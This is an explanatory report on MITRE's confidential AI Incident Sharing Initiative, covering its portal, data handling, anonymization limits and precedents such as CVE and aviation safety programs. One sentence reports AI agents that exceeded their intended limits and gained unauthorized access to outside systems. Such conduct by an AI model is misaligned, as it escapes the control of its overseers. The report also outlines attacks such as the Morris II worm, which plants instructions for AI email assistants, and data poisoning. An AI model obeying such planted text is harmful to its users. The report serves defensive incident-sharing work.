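# How MITRE's AI Incident Sharing Initiative Handles Confidential Reports of AI Security Incidents

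## What is the AI Incident Sharing Initiative, and why did MITRE start it?

The AI Incident Sharing Initiative is a voluntary scheme for reporting attacks on AI systems and accidents involving them. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, launched it in autumn 2024. Anyone can file a report through a public website, the portal. MITRE keeps the report in a private database and shares anonymized data with the trusted community, a group of organizations it has admitted. MITRE (2024) said the scheme was meant to improve collective awareness of threats to AI systems and, eventually, the defense of those systems.

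### MITRE, its Center and ATLAS

MITRE works for government agencies and alongside private companies, and it had experience pooling sensitive information before it turned to AI. It runs CVE, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, for the US government, and it takes part in ASIAS, a program in which aviation organizations share safety data.

The AI Incident Sharing Initiative came from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, then run by MITRE's technology foundation, MITRE Engenuity. The Center is a privately funded nonprofit whose members are companies and other non-governmental organizations with skilled security teams. "Threat-informed defense" means studying how attackers behave and designing defenses based on that behavior. The Center says it worked with more than 750 researchers from 46 organizations and released 40 open-source projects in its first five years.

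The Center built the initiative around ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older and widely used catalog of attacks on conventional computer systems. The ATLAS website opened in June 2021 with 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reported 33 case studies in September 2025, and EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organization, has since counted 57.

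A case study breaks an attack into steps. Liaghati and Baker (2024), the head of ATLAS and the Center's director, presented one in which two people in China bought photographs of faces on the black market and turned them into crude videos of heads moving and eyes blinking. They altered a cheap phone to play these videos to a facial recognition system in place of a live camera feed. This let them open accounts, which they used to send invoices from a shell company through the local tax system and steal $77 million. A security team at another organization can read the steps and check whether its own facial recognition system is vulnerable to the same attack.

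### From ATLAS to the portal

Everything in an ATLAS case study is public, which limits what a victim will disclose in one. MITRE was working on an alternative before the initiative had a name. In a November fact sheet, MITRE (2023) listed "protected or anonymized threat reporting" alongside its public case studies and described such reporting as a historical strength it was building on. According to the 2024 announcement, this earlier collaboration in the ATLAS community took place over the two years before the launch, so from about autumn 2022. The announcement does not give the number of incidents the participants exchanged.

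The formal project, Secure AI, began on June 11, 2024. *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems* (Sundar, 2024) describes one of its four tasks as expanding ATLAS through "incident sharing metrics and mechanisms". The Center asked companies for expertise and money, and separately asked for contributors willing to share data on AI incidents.

MITRE lists sixteen collaborators, including Microsoft, Intel, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, banks such as Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, security firms such as CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer, and FS-ISAC, a membership body through which financial firms share threat information. Most of them use AI systems or sell security for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list. The initiative therefore developed more among organizations that an attack on an AI product would harm than among the companies that train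 the largest models.

The first version of the portal went live in September 2024, according to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), which the project team wrote at the end of that month. MITRE announced the portal publicly on October 2.

Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, a 2025 trade article, says MITRE launched the site that April, which is almost certainly a mistake. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024) had covered the working portal the previous October. Two MITRE posts from spring 2025 also attribute the launch to the 2024 project. Sundar (2025) described a plan to "expedite" incident sharing during the coming year in *Threat-Informed Defense is a Mindset, Not a Technique* on April 22, and repeated it in May in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025).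 Neither post mentions a new version of the site. Someone may have read the April post as a launch notice, though this is a guess.

Secure AI itself continued, and its 2025 round had 17 members, making it the largest project in the history of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, according to the Center's *2025 Impact Report*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) reports that the Center has since committed to keeping Secure AI as a permanent effort.

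### The problem MITRE wanted to solve

MITRE started the initiative because it saw a growing need for real-world data on attacks against AI systems, Christina Liaghati told IT Brew shortly after the launch. It wanted to get that data "outside of an organization's single view" so that others could decide which risks to deal with first. For example, a bank whose fraud detector starts missing obvious cases can't tell from its own logs whether the model is faulty or someone is attacking banks across the sector. If ten banks share what they have seen, they may be able to tell.

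However, a company that admits it was attacked may frighten customers and investors, while other companies get most of the benefit. Liaghati said MITRE addresses this by sanitizing and anonymizing what it shares, so that organizations need not worry about damage to their reputation.

There is some evidence that fear for reputation keeps companies from reporting incidents, though MITRE did not publish a survey or count to show it. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) presents a reporting format for AI security incidents that was designed with the help of practitioners, and early feedback was that it asked for details a company might not want to disclose. The paper also reports that most existing databases of AI incidents draw on media articles and not on reports from the organizations involved. Reputation is probably not the only obstacle. *AI Security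 Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, also lists antitrust law, legal liability and contracts. Removing a company's name from the shared data does little to help if a contract forbids the company to share at all.

Reports may also be scarce because few attacks of this kind happen. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on attacking AI is extensive, while documented incidents in working systems remain relatively few. It cites studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on a model, because the ordinary methods are cheaper and more reliable. Public data can't show whether attacks are rare or victims are keeping quiet about them. A confidential store of reports could help answer that, provided that victims use it.

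MITRE also had no settled government channel to join. Less than a month before the launch, a committee of the US House of Representatives had approved a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology examine the need for voluntary reporting of AI security and safety incidents. Liaghati welcomed the bill and saw room for several such efforts. The matter is still unsettled more than two years later. A presidential task force is weighing how AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure should share information about safety incidents and AI-powered cyberattacks, according to THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026).

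### Incident, vulnerability and near miss

People in this field use "incident" loosely, and how they define it affects what belongs in a database. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event, or a series of events, that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can access information, integrity means that the information is accurate and complete, and availability means that authorized users can use the system when they need it. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

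A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. One vulnerability can lead to many incidents, and a single incident may depend on several vulnerabilities, so Bieringer and colleagues record the two separately and link them. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

ShadowRay, which Colter and colleagues added to ATLAS in 2024, illustrates the difference between a vulnerability, an incident and a near miss. Ray is software that spreads AI computing work across many machines. The part that accepts new jobs did not check whether the sender had permission to submit them. This missing check was the vulnerability, and security scans did not include it because people disputed whether it was a flaw or a feature. Over seven months, unknown attackers used it to run their own jobs on other people's machines, stealing sensitive data and mining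 cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost to the users of almost $1 billion. Each break-in that did damage was an incident. An operator who spotted a stranger's job in the queue and deleted it before it ran would have had a near miss.

Organizations differ on what they call a vulnerability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives jailbreaks and data poisoning as examples of vulnerabilities, although both terms more naturally describe attacks. Two databases that classify such cases differently could contain the same facts but have very different incident counts.

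### Anonymous, confidential and anonymized

Suppose an engineer at a bank discovers that someone has inserted false records into the data used to train the bank's fraud detector. If the engineer tells MITRE in an unsigned message from a throwaway account, the report is anonymous. MITRE never learns who sent it, so it can't leak the name or ask follow-up questions. If the engineer instead gives their own name and the bank's on the understanding that MITRE will not reveal them, the report is confidential. MITRE might then share anonymized data with the trusted community, saying that a large financial firm had found tampered training data in its fraud detector but leaving out the bank's name, the city and the date.

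MITRE's scheme combines confidential reporting with anonymized data. Liaghati and Baker write that organizations share incidents with MITRE under a data sharing agreement, and that MITRE stores them in a protected database. MITRE also considers the reporter's organization for membership of the trusted community. It would need to know the organization's identity for both the agreement and the membership decision. Bieringer and colleagues would instead let both the reporter and the organization stay fully anonymous where the setting calls for it.

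Anonymization hides the bank's identity from other members of the community but not from MITRE, so the engineer is relying on MITRE's promise to keep it confidential.

### What MITRE counts, and what it keeps private

MITRE invites reports of "attacks or accidents" that involved AI-enabled systems, and Sundar's 2025 posts use the phrase "attacks and failures". Both phrases are broader than the usual idea of a security incident, which involves an attacker and a victim. Bieringer and colleagues, for instance, want the attacker's malicious intent recorded to confirm that an event is an AI security incident. MITRE would accept a report of a model that leaked customer records through a careless update, even though the leak would fail that check because there was no attacker.

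It is less clear which incidents the scheme covers. Colter and colleagues call it a safe space for "AI assurance" incidents, and Liaghati and Baker's presentation divides AI assurance into seven properties, including security, fairness and reliability. Read literally, that definition could cover a biased hiring model. But the same presentation limits its subject to the security of AI systems, and outsiders have tended to see the scheme as a place to report attacks. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which audited the available reporting forms, describes MITRE's as one for "adversarial incidents", and Anti-Corruption Report lists only malicious acts. Someone with an accident to report could easily conclude that the portal was not meant for it.

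Accidents have become more pressing with AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorized access to outside systems, though nobody had attacked the agents. MITRE's wording appears to cover such events as accidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that MITRE's reporting work deals with AI systems in general rather than the particular features of agents.

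MITRE also wants reports of some events that caused no harm. Liaghati and Baker asked companies to submit reports of successful red-team exercises, in which in-house or hired testers play the attacker. These exercises are not incidents in the strict sense, but they can demonstrate that a vulnerability is real.

ATLAS publishes both kinds of material together. Alongside ShadowRay, it has a case study of Morris II, a worm that researchers built to spread through AI email assistants by planting instructions that the assistants copied into their replies. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded ATLAS techniques by the evidence behind them: "feasible" if they have worked in research, "demonstrated" if they have worked in a red-team exercise or a realistic demonstration, and "realized" if an attacker has used them in a real incident.

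ATLAS and the private incident store differ mainly in who can read them. Anyone can open an ATLAS case study, and it may name the product and the victim. For ShadowRay, Liaghati and Baker cite research that the security firm Oligo had already published. The private store is for incidents that might otherwise never become public, and the trusted community sees them only as anonymized data. Secure AI's original plan was for incident sharing to help ATLAS grow, so MITRE evidently expected some of what it learned in private to reach ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter reported more than 20 new case studies in May 2026 but did not trace any of them to the portal.

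## How does an organization report an incident, and who sees the data?

An organization first fills in a web form on the portal. The data sharing agreement, the protected database and the release of anonymized data come later. Liaghati and Baker (2024) proposed adding dashboards that would show trends across many incidents. MITRE has published a fair amount about the form but very little about what happens after someone submits it.

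### What the form asks, and how STIX 2.1 stores it

Suppose the bank engineer who found false records in the fraud detector's training data decides to report them. Colter and colleagues name four kinds of information that matter for improving defenses:

- **Affected AI artifacts:** the components the attacker touched, here the training data and the model trained on it.
- **Affected system and users:** the service that screens payments, and the customers who rely on it.
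- **Attacker:** perhaps only that the person could write to the bank's data store.
- **Detection:** how the engineer noticed, for example through a jump in missed fraud.

The detection details may be the most useful to another bank, because they suggest where to look.

The project team based its incident record on a "bundle" in STIX 2.1, a machine-readable format that security teams already use to exchange information about threats. STIX breaks a report into objects, each with a type and an identifier, and links them with separate relationship objects. A bundle is the file that holds them all. The engineer's report could contain an identity object for the bank, an attack-pattern object for data poisoning and, if anyone knew something about the culprit, a threat-actor object. A relationship object would then record that this actor used this attack pattern. The standard's own incident object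 holds little more than a name and a description, so the details specific to AI have to go into other objects or added fields.

Colter and colleagues also converted ATLAS to STIX 2.1, so a report can cite an ATLAS technique by its identifier and software can count how many reports involve that technique. The format should make reports easier to anonymize too, since a program can delete the identity object and leave the rest. The engineer's written account is harder to clean because any sentence could contain a clue to the bank's identity.

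### How long the form is

Shortly after the launch, Liaghati told IT Brew that MITRE had limited the number of required fields to make sharing easier. But *FLARE-AI*, which compared 12 reporting systems, found that MITRE's form had the most fields overall. On July 20, 2025, the form had 53 fields, 15 of them required.

The table compares it with five of the others. CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency, CERT/CC is a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, and the AI Incident Database is a public collection drawn largely from news reports. The table gives ranges where some questions depend on earlier answers.

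| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Accepts anonymous reports | Route to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | 15 | 53 | No | No |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic (via HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (via Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |

Liaghati's description is accurate if "limited" means a small share of the form, since a reporter can skip 38 of the 53 fields. It is not very accurate when the form is compared with others, because only CISA's requires more. The form may also have grown in the nine months between the interview and the audit.

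MITRE does get more information by using a long form. *FLARE-AI* found that the form covers 19 categories of information, more than any other form in the survey that the public can submit. Only a framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, covers more, and it is not yet a public form. Among the experts the researchers consulted, those who file reports wanted simple forms, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to act on.

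A long form can still omit details that defenders want. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, called MITRE's initiative a suitable approach but argued for more detail on an AI system's intended purpose, supply chain and existing security measures. In the bank's case, that would mean recording where the training data came from and which checks the false records had passed. Their own scheme has just over 25 questions, and they concede that critics may find that too many. They suggest importing answers from model cards, the standard descriptions many developers already write for their models.

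*FLARE-AI* found that three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports and nine offer a route to public disclosure, but MITRE's does neither. An employee whose managers would rather keep an incident quiet therefore has to give a name to use the portal. The audit also found that only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already made the problem public or is about to. MITRE would benefit from asking this, since what it needs to remove from a report depends on what outsiders already know.

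The form also lacks guidance on child sexual abuse material. If someone tricks a company's image generator into producing such material, the company could break the law by attaching the evidence to its report. Of the systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

### The agreement and the database

The data sharing agreement is the reporter's main protection, but MITRE has not published its terms. It is also unclear when an organization enters into the agreement. The reporter might accept standard terms on the website, or the organization's lawyers might have to negotiate a contract before anyone sends details, which for a bank could take longer than dealing with the incident.

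The terms matter most when someone else wants the report. If customers sue the bank over the fraud, their lawyers might demand MITRE's copy, and it is unclear whether the agreement requires MITRE to warn the bank or contest the demand. It is also unclear whether the bank could withdraw a report after sending it, and whether organizations that receive the anonymized data must promise not to try to identify whom it describes.

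MITRE has published no retention rules for the database either, so the original report, including the bank's name, could remain there for years after the anonymized version is shared. "Protected" presumably means that MITRE restricts access to the database, but it has not described the restrictions.

MITRE has not said who anonymizes the reports. Its staff seem most likely to, since they hold the originals, but the reporter might do some of the work before submitting. Liaghati's assurance to IT Brew about anonymization was unconditional, but Liaghati and Baker wrote in their slides only that data "can be anonymized" for sharing. A cautious company would want to read the anonymized version before anyone else does, and MITRE has not said whether it allows this.

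### Why removing the name may not hide the victim

A description can identify a victim without naming it if only one organization fits. "A large financial firm" doesn't, because it could be any of hundreds. The face recognition fraud in ATLAS, in which two people in China used animated photographs to get into a tax system, is a good test of whether a description identifies the victim, because one of MITRE's fact sheets leaves out the name. The case is public, and MITRE had no need to conceal the victim.

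In that fact sheet, MITRE (2023) says an attack on a facial recognition system used by "a foreign tax authority" caused losses of over $77 million. A reader can find the omitted details by searching for the ones given. AVID (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, gives the same sum and names the Shanghai government tax office's facial recognition service. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* adds the suspects' surnames, the year they began (2018) and the district whose prosecutors handled the case.

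To hide the tax office, an editor would have to remove the sum, the country and the dates, and replace "tax authority" with something like "an organization that checks identities remotely". The editor would also have to remove the shell company and the invoices, because they suggest a tax system. The remaining record would describe attackers who bought photographs and personal details, animated the faces, fed the video to a face recognition system and opened accounts in other people's names.

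A report without identifying details would still contain much of what a security team needs. Prompt Risk DB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* retells the ATLAS case in eight steps and lists the attackers' tools, none of which identifies the tax office. The attackers used customized low-end phones, modified versions of Android, a virtual camera app, and software that makes a still photograph blink.

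An editor who cut too much could mislead defenders, though. One suspect in this attack explained that the phone's camera never started and the system received the prepared video directly. If the editor wrote only that attackers "showed a fake video" to the system, a bank might assume they held a screen up to a camera, and buy software that detects screen glare but could easily miss this attack.

Defenders would lose other things even with careful editing:

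- Without the word "tax", other tax authorities would not learn that criminals wanted access to their invoicing systems.
- Without the sum, a security manager would find it harder to argue for spending money on the problem.
- Without the dates, nobody could ask how long the fraud ran before anyone noticed.

Anonymization would also make mistakes harder for readers to catch. According to MITRE's slides, the attackers stole $77 million from the tax authority. But the South China Morning Post reported that prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, or about $76.2 million, which is not the same as cash taken from the tax office. Anyone can check this because the case is public, whereas a member of the trusted community with only an anonymized record would have to trust MITRE's figure.

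Even the stripped-down record might not stop readers from identifying the Shanghai case today, because the newspaper also described the method. The record would protect a victim better if the incident had never reached the press. But prosecutors or journalists could publicize the incident a year later, when members would already have copies of the record to match against the news. Even without news coverage, banks that share vendors and hire each other's staff may recognize a competitor's system from a technical description that wouldn't identify it to the public.

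The AVID entry credits a security team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, rather than the tax office. This suggests another gap in the protections. Anyone can submit an incident to MITRE, so a security vendor could presumably report an attack on one of its clients. The agreement might then cover only MITRE and the vendor, and the client, which has the most to lose, might not know about it. MITRE has not published a rule on whether the victim must consent.

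### Who gets into the trusted community

MITRE said in its launch announcement that once someone submits an incident, "their organization will be considered for membership" in the trusted community. IT Brew described organizations as submitting information "in exchange for membership", which is a stronger promise than MITRE made. Under MITRE's wording, the bank could report its incident, be turned down for membership, and never see anyone else's data.

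MITRE has good reason to keep some discretion over whom it admits. If it admitted everyone who submitted a report, an attacker could invent an incident, join, and read about the weaknesses of real companies. But MITRE has not published its admission criteria, a timetable for decisions or a list of members. A company deciding whether to report can't tell how likely it is to be admitted. It also can't check whether a competitor will read the anonymized version of its report, which might matter more to the company than admission.

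It is also unclear whether an organization can join without reporting anything. MITRE describes the members as "trusted contributors", which suggests they are expected to supply data as well as receive it. A hospital that has just bought its first AI system might badly need warnings but have no incident to report. Liaghati and Baker's invitation to submit successful red-team exercises could let it join, if it can afford to run one. The sixteen collaborators on the original project may have become members automatically, but MITRE has not confirmed this.

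MITRE has not published a format or a schedule for the data that members receive. In December 2024, two months after the launch, Liaghati and Baker were still asking organizations to test the submission system and to tell MITRE what information they would want to receive. MITRE had a working form by then but apparently had not decided what members would get.

The dashboards were at an earlier stage. The slide showing one is labeled "Notional Dashboard Concept", and MITRE has not announced a finished version. A working dashboard would combine many reports, so the bank might learn that data poisoning reports rose from three to twelve in a quarter without seeing any single case. This would expose victims less than individual records do, if there were enough reports. If a chart showed one incident at a hospital in June, members who had heard rumors could probably guess which hospital it was.

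### How much organizations have used it

MITRE has published no count of submissions, members or data releases, so the public cannot tell how many reports the private store holds. Liaghati and Baker's slides list more than 150 organizations as "engaged in ATLAS", but that figure describes users of the public knowledge base, not members of the trusted community.

Few AI researchers may be using the portal. *FLARE-AI* found that many of the researchers consulted did not know about existing reporting options, and that they were even less aware of coordinators such as CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than software security experts were. But the initiative is aimed mainly at companies' security teams, which may know it better.

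The FLARE-AI project could eventually make reporting easier. Besides the audit, it built a form, with MITRE's help, that has six required fields and can send one report to several organizations at once. The form's machine-readable reports aren't in STIX format, so someone would have to translate them for MITRE's database. They would also still need to fit MITRE's data sharing agreement.

MITRE's own updates leave the portal's current status uncertain. In May 2025, Sundar listed faster incident sharing as one of four tasks for the next phase of Secure AI. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported on the completed phase without mentioning the portal. They described new ways for the community to propose techniques, mitigations and case studies for ATLAS. They also described a first "Rapid Response Report", which feeds into ATLAS too and is meant as a quicker way to analyze emerging AI security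 incidents.

Cunningham and Dotter's omission of the portal does not show that MITRE has closed it. Their post is a short summary of achievements, and it also omits another of Sundar's four tasks, a plan for reproducible reports of AI vulnerabilities. MITRE may have had nothing it could share about a confidential scheme, or the scheme may have received little attention that year. The latest firm evidence that the portal was open is the audit's visit to the form in July 2025.

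## What does the design take from CVE, aviation safety and threat-intelligence sharing?

MITRE presents the initiative as a successor to sharing programs it already runs. Colter and colleagues write that it will serve AI "just as" CVE serves cybersecurity and ASIAS serves aviation. But those programs have little in common, because CVE exists to publish information and ASIAS keeps airlines' data out of public view. MITRE also borrowed from ISACs, through which companies exchange threat information.

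| | MITRE's initiative | CVE | ASIAS | ISACs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people report** | Attacks on AI systems and accidents | Vulnerabilities in products | Flight data and safety reports | Threats and attacks that members see |
| **Who may see it** | Trusted community, as anonymized data | Everyone | Participants, mostly as combined figures | Members |
| **What protects the reporter** | A data sharing agreement | Little, since entries describe products and not victims | Agreements, anonymization and federal rules | Membership rules, sharing labels and a 2015 law |
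| **Who pays** | Center members, at least for development | CISA | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Mostly members |
| **Who governs** | MITRE | A board from industry, government and research | A joint board of the FAA and industry | Usually a board of members |

### CVE: a neutral operator, but a public list

A CVE entry starts when someone finds a flaw and reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority, an organization, often the product's maker, authorized to issue identifiers for certain products. The authority reserves a number, and the public list shows only that number until the authority publishes the details, which gives the maker time to prepare a fix. The published entry lists the affected versions, describes the flaw and links to a public reference. CVE-2023-25661, which Bieringer and colleagues cite as an entry that affects AI, describes a bad input that crashes TensorFlow,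 a machine-learning library. Anyone who runs TensorFlow can look up the number and check whether their version has the flaw.

CVE keeps information secret only temporarily, so that it can publish safely. Its entries also name products, whereas an incident report concerns a victim. The missing permission check in Ray, which attackers exploited in the ShadowRay case, has a CVE entry with a note that Ray's maker disputes it. The entry does not identify the owners of the machines the attackers hijacked. CVE has therefore never needed to persuade victims to come forward, which is the initiative's main difficulty. Running CVE since 1999 has given MITRE a record as a neutral operator among competing software companies.

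Many attacks on AI would not fit in CVE. If someone puts false records into one bank's training data, there may be no product version for other banks to patch. Bieringer and colleagues consider AI vulnerabilities fundamentally different from ordinary ones, but they still propose a body similar to CVE's numbering authorities to oversee the reviewing and labeling of AI incidents. They expect this work could become expensive as reports increase. MITRE has not announced such a body for the portal.

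CVE also shows the danger of depending on one funder. On April 15, 2025, a MITRE vice president warned the CVE board that the government contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it at the last moment for 11 months. Some board members announced a separate CVE Foundation, arguing that a list used worldwide should not depend on a single government sponsor. The extension ended in March 2026. In a comparison dated July 2026, Bieringer and colleagues found that four of nine AI incident databases still linked to CVE.

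Companies paid for the initiative's development through the Center, so a budget cut at one federal agency would not necessarily close it, but those companies could lose interest. CVE's near-closure caused an outcry because so many security teams use the list. Far fewer people would notice if a private store of reports shut down.

### ASIAS: the closer precedent

The FAA, which regulates US aviation, set up ASIAS with the industry in 2007, and MITRE operates it. Airlines contribute flight-recorder data, such as speed and altitude, and written safety reports from pilots and other staff. MITRE combines these with weather, air traffic and other data. The participants agree to use the results only for safety, and analysts do not single out individual airlines. Under the programs that supply the data, the FAA generally can't use it to punish an airline or a pilot, except for crimes and deliberate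 violations.

In return, an airline can compare itself with the rest of the industry. Suppose 4% of its landings at one airport are too fast. It can't tell from its own data whether its pilots need training or the approach to that airport is difficult. If the combined figure for all airlines is also about 4%, the approach is more likely to be the cause. A bank whose fraud detector starts failing has the same problem, and MITRE's proposed dashboards would offer a similar comparison.

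ASIAS is the closer precedent because competitors entrust MITRE with facts about their own operations, and MITRE gives them back a picture of the whole industry without revealing who contributed what. However, aviation has several advantages that AI lacks:

- **A regulator:** Airlines and pilots know that the FAA can penalize them, so a promise not to use their reports for that purpose is valuable. The United States has no equivalent federal regulator for AI, and MITRE can't offer leniency on behalf of the agencies that supervise banks or hospitals.
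- **Common data:** Speed at landing means much the same thing at every airline. "Missed fraud" can mean different things at two banks, and putting both reports into STIX would not make the figures comparable.
- **Legal protection:** Federal rules restrict what the FAA may disclose from voluntary safety programs, and a 2012 law exempts ASIAS analyses from public-records requests. No law protects AI incident reports specifically in this way.

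### What nine other industries found

Confidential reporting has worked very well in aviation, but copying it has proved difficult. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Its main aviation example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, rather than ASIAS. Pilots and others have sent the Aviation Safety Reporting System more than two million individual reports since 1975.

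Wei and Heim attribute this success partly to the system being run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA also removes identifying details, the FAA can't normally use the reports for enforcement, and the industry helped design the system. MITRE's initiative has some of the same features: MITRE is not a regulator, it promises anonymization, and it developed the scheme with companies.

The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential reporting system for railroads, modeled on aviation's, and also had NASA run it. Only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. So a trusted operator and a promise of confidentiality are not enough to get companies to join and stay, even in an industry with a federal regulator. Companies also need to see that their reports lead to something useful, and MITRE's published accounts don't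 yet contain much evidence of that.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. The harms from general-purpose AI are also spread over many industries, and another of the FAA's voluntary programs relies on labor unions, which barely exist in AI companies. Competition between developers may matter less for MITRE, because few of its collaborators are AI developers, and banks and security firms have long shared threat information with competitors.

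A more serious limitation of the study as evidence about MITRE is that it excludes security incidents. Wei and Heim say that sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks, whereas sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning. This supports sharing reports of attacks only within a closed community, since an attacker could use the details. The case for restricting reports of accidents is weaker, but MITRE accepts both kinds of report through the same portal.

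Three other findings bear on MITRE's design:

- **Near misses:** In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. MITRE did not mention near misses when it invited reports at the launch, so it may be missing the most plentiful source of lessons.
- **Lawsuits:** In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit demand documents. AI companies may well feel the same, which is a reason for MITRE to publish its terms.
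- **Accountability:** Few systems manage both to help people learn and to hold companies responsible, because fear of punishment discourages voluntary reports. MITRE's scheme is for learning. Mandatory reporting can achieve other things: a 2023 study by Kesari found that requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average.

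### ISACs, STIX and the Traffic Light Protocol

Companies shared information about cyberattacks long before MITRE built the portal. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged industries to form ISACs, and financial firms founded FS-ISAC, one of MITRE's collaborators, the following year. A member can report a malicious web address or a new kind of fraud, and the ISAC's staff can circulate the warning without naming the member. Other members can then block the address before the attackers reach them.

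Threat-intelligence sharing depends on reciprocity. Every member wants warnings, but preparing them takes time and carries some risk, so a company may be tempted to read other members' reports without contributing any. Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) counter this partly through personal trust, because people who know each other are more willing to return a favor. MITRE's membership rule encourages a first contribution, but its public description doesn't mention any requirement to keep contributing.

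The initiative also covers many industries, whereas an ISAC serves one. If the bank with the tampered fraud detector reports to FS-ISAC, the report goes to other financial firms, which probably run similar systems but might recognize the bank. MITRE's collaborators from other industries are less likely to identify the bank, but fewer of them will find a warning about fraud detection useful.

MITRE's choice of STIX helps the two kinds of group work together. MITRE originally developed STIX for the Department of Homeland Security in the early 2010s, then handed it to OASIS, an industry standards body, in 2015. Many ISAC members already have software that reads it. Wei and Heim write that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 uncoordinated requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates, and that the resulting data is hard to combine.

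Security teams also use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell a recipient how far they may pass information on:

- **RED:** only the individuals who received it.
- **AMBER+STRICT:** people in the recipient's organization who need to know.
- **AMBER:** those people, plus the organization's clients who need to know.
- **GREEN:** the recipient's wider community, but not the public.
- **CLEAR:** anyone.

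The choice would matter to the bank because some of MITRE's collaborators sell security services. If MITRE labeled the bank's anonymized report AMBER, a security firm in the trusted community could warn clients who needed to know, which AMBER+STRICT would not allow. STIX 2.1 can carry such labels, but neither MITRE's launch announcement nor Colter and colleagues' description of the project mentions them, so it is unclear whether MITRE's data includes them. The labels are a convention and not a law, so to enforce the limits, MITRE would need to put them in its agreements.

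### What the 2015 Act protects

The main US law on this kind of sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets companies share information about cyber threats with each other and the government, and protects them from lawsuits over the sharing. It also exempts them from antitrust law for that sharing and keeps what they share from being released under public-records laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Before sharing, companies must remove personal information not directly related to the threat.

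As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force, but only until December 11. It first lapsed in September 2025, when its original ten-year term ended. On November 12, Congress revived it through January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). It then lapsed again for a few days until a funding law extended it to September 30 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, 2026). Another stopgap set the current expiry date (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

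A longer renewal has stalled in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long-term extension to include limits on CISA, which he says has threatened free speech. The House's version of the annual defense bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate's would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Another short extension could come with the next stopgap funding bill, which Congress had not passed by November 30 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

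If the Act lapses again, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected, but new reports would not be. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell a company to wait before reporting.

### Would the Act cover a report to MITRE?

A report of an attack would probably qualify. The Act covers sharing between private organizations, including nonprofits, so the bank would not have to send its report through the government. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. But its definition of a "cyber threat indicator" includes information needed to describe how someone exploited a security vulnerability, and the harm that resulted. An account of how an intruder inserted false records into training data seems to fit. Other answers on MITRE's long form might not fit if they describe the bank's business and are not needed to explain the attack.

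The Act does not count an action as a cybersecurity threat if it only violates a consumer product's terms of service. Someone who persuades a public chatbot to write forbidden material may have done only that, so the chatbot's developer couldn't be sure that the Act protected its report.

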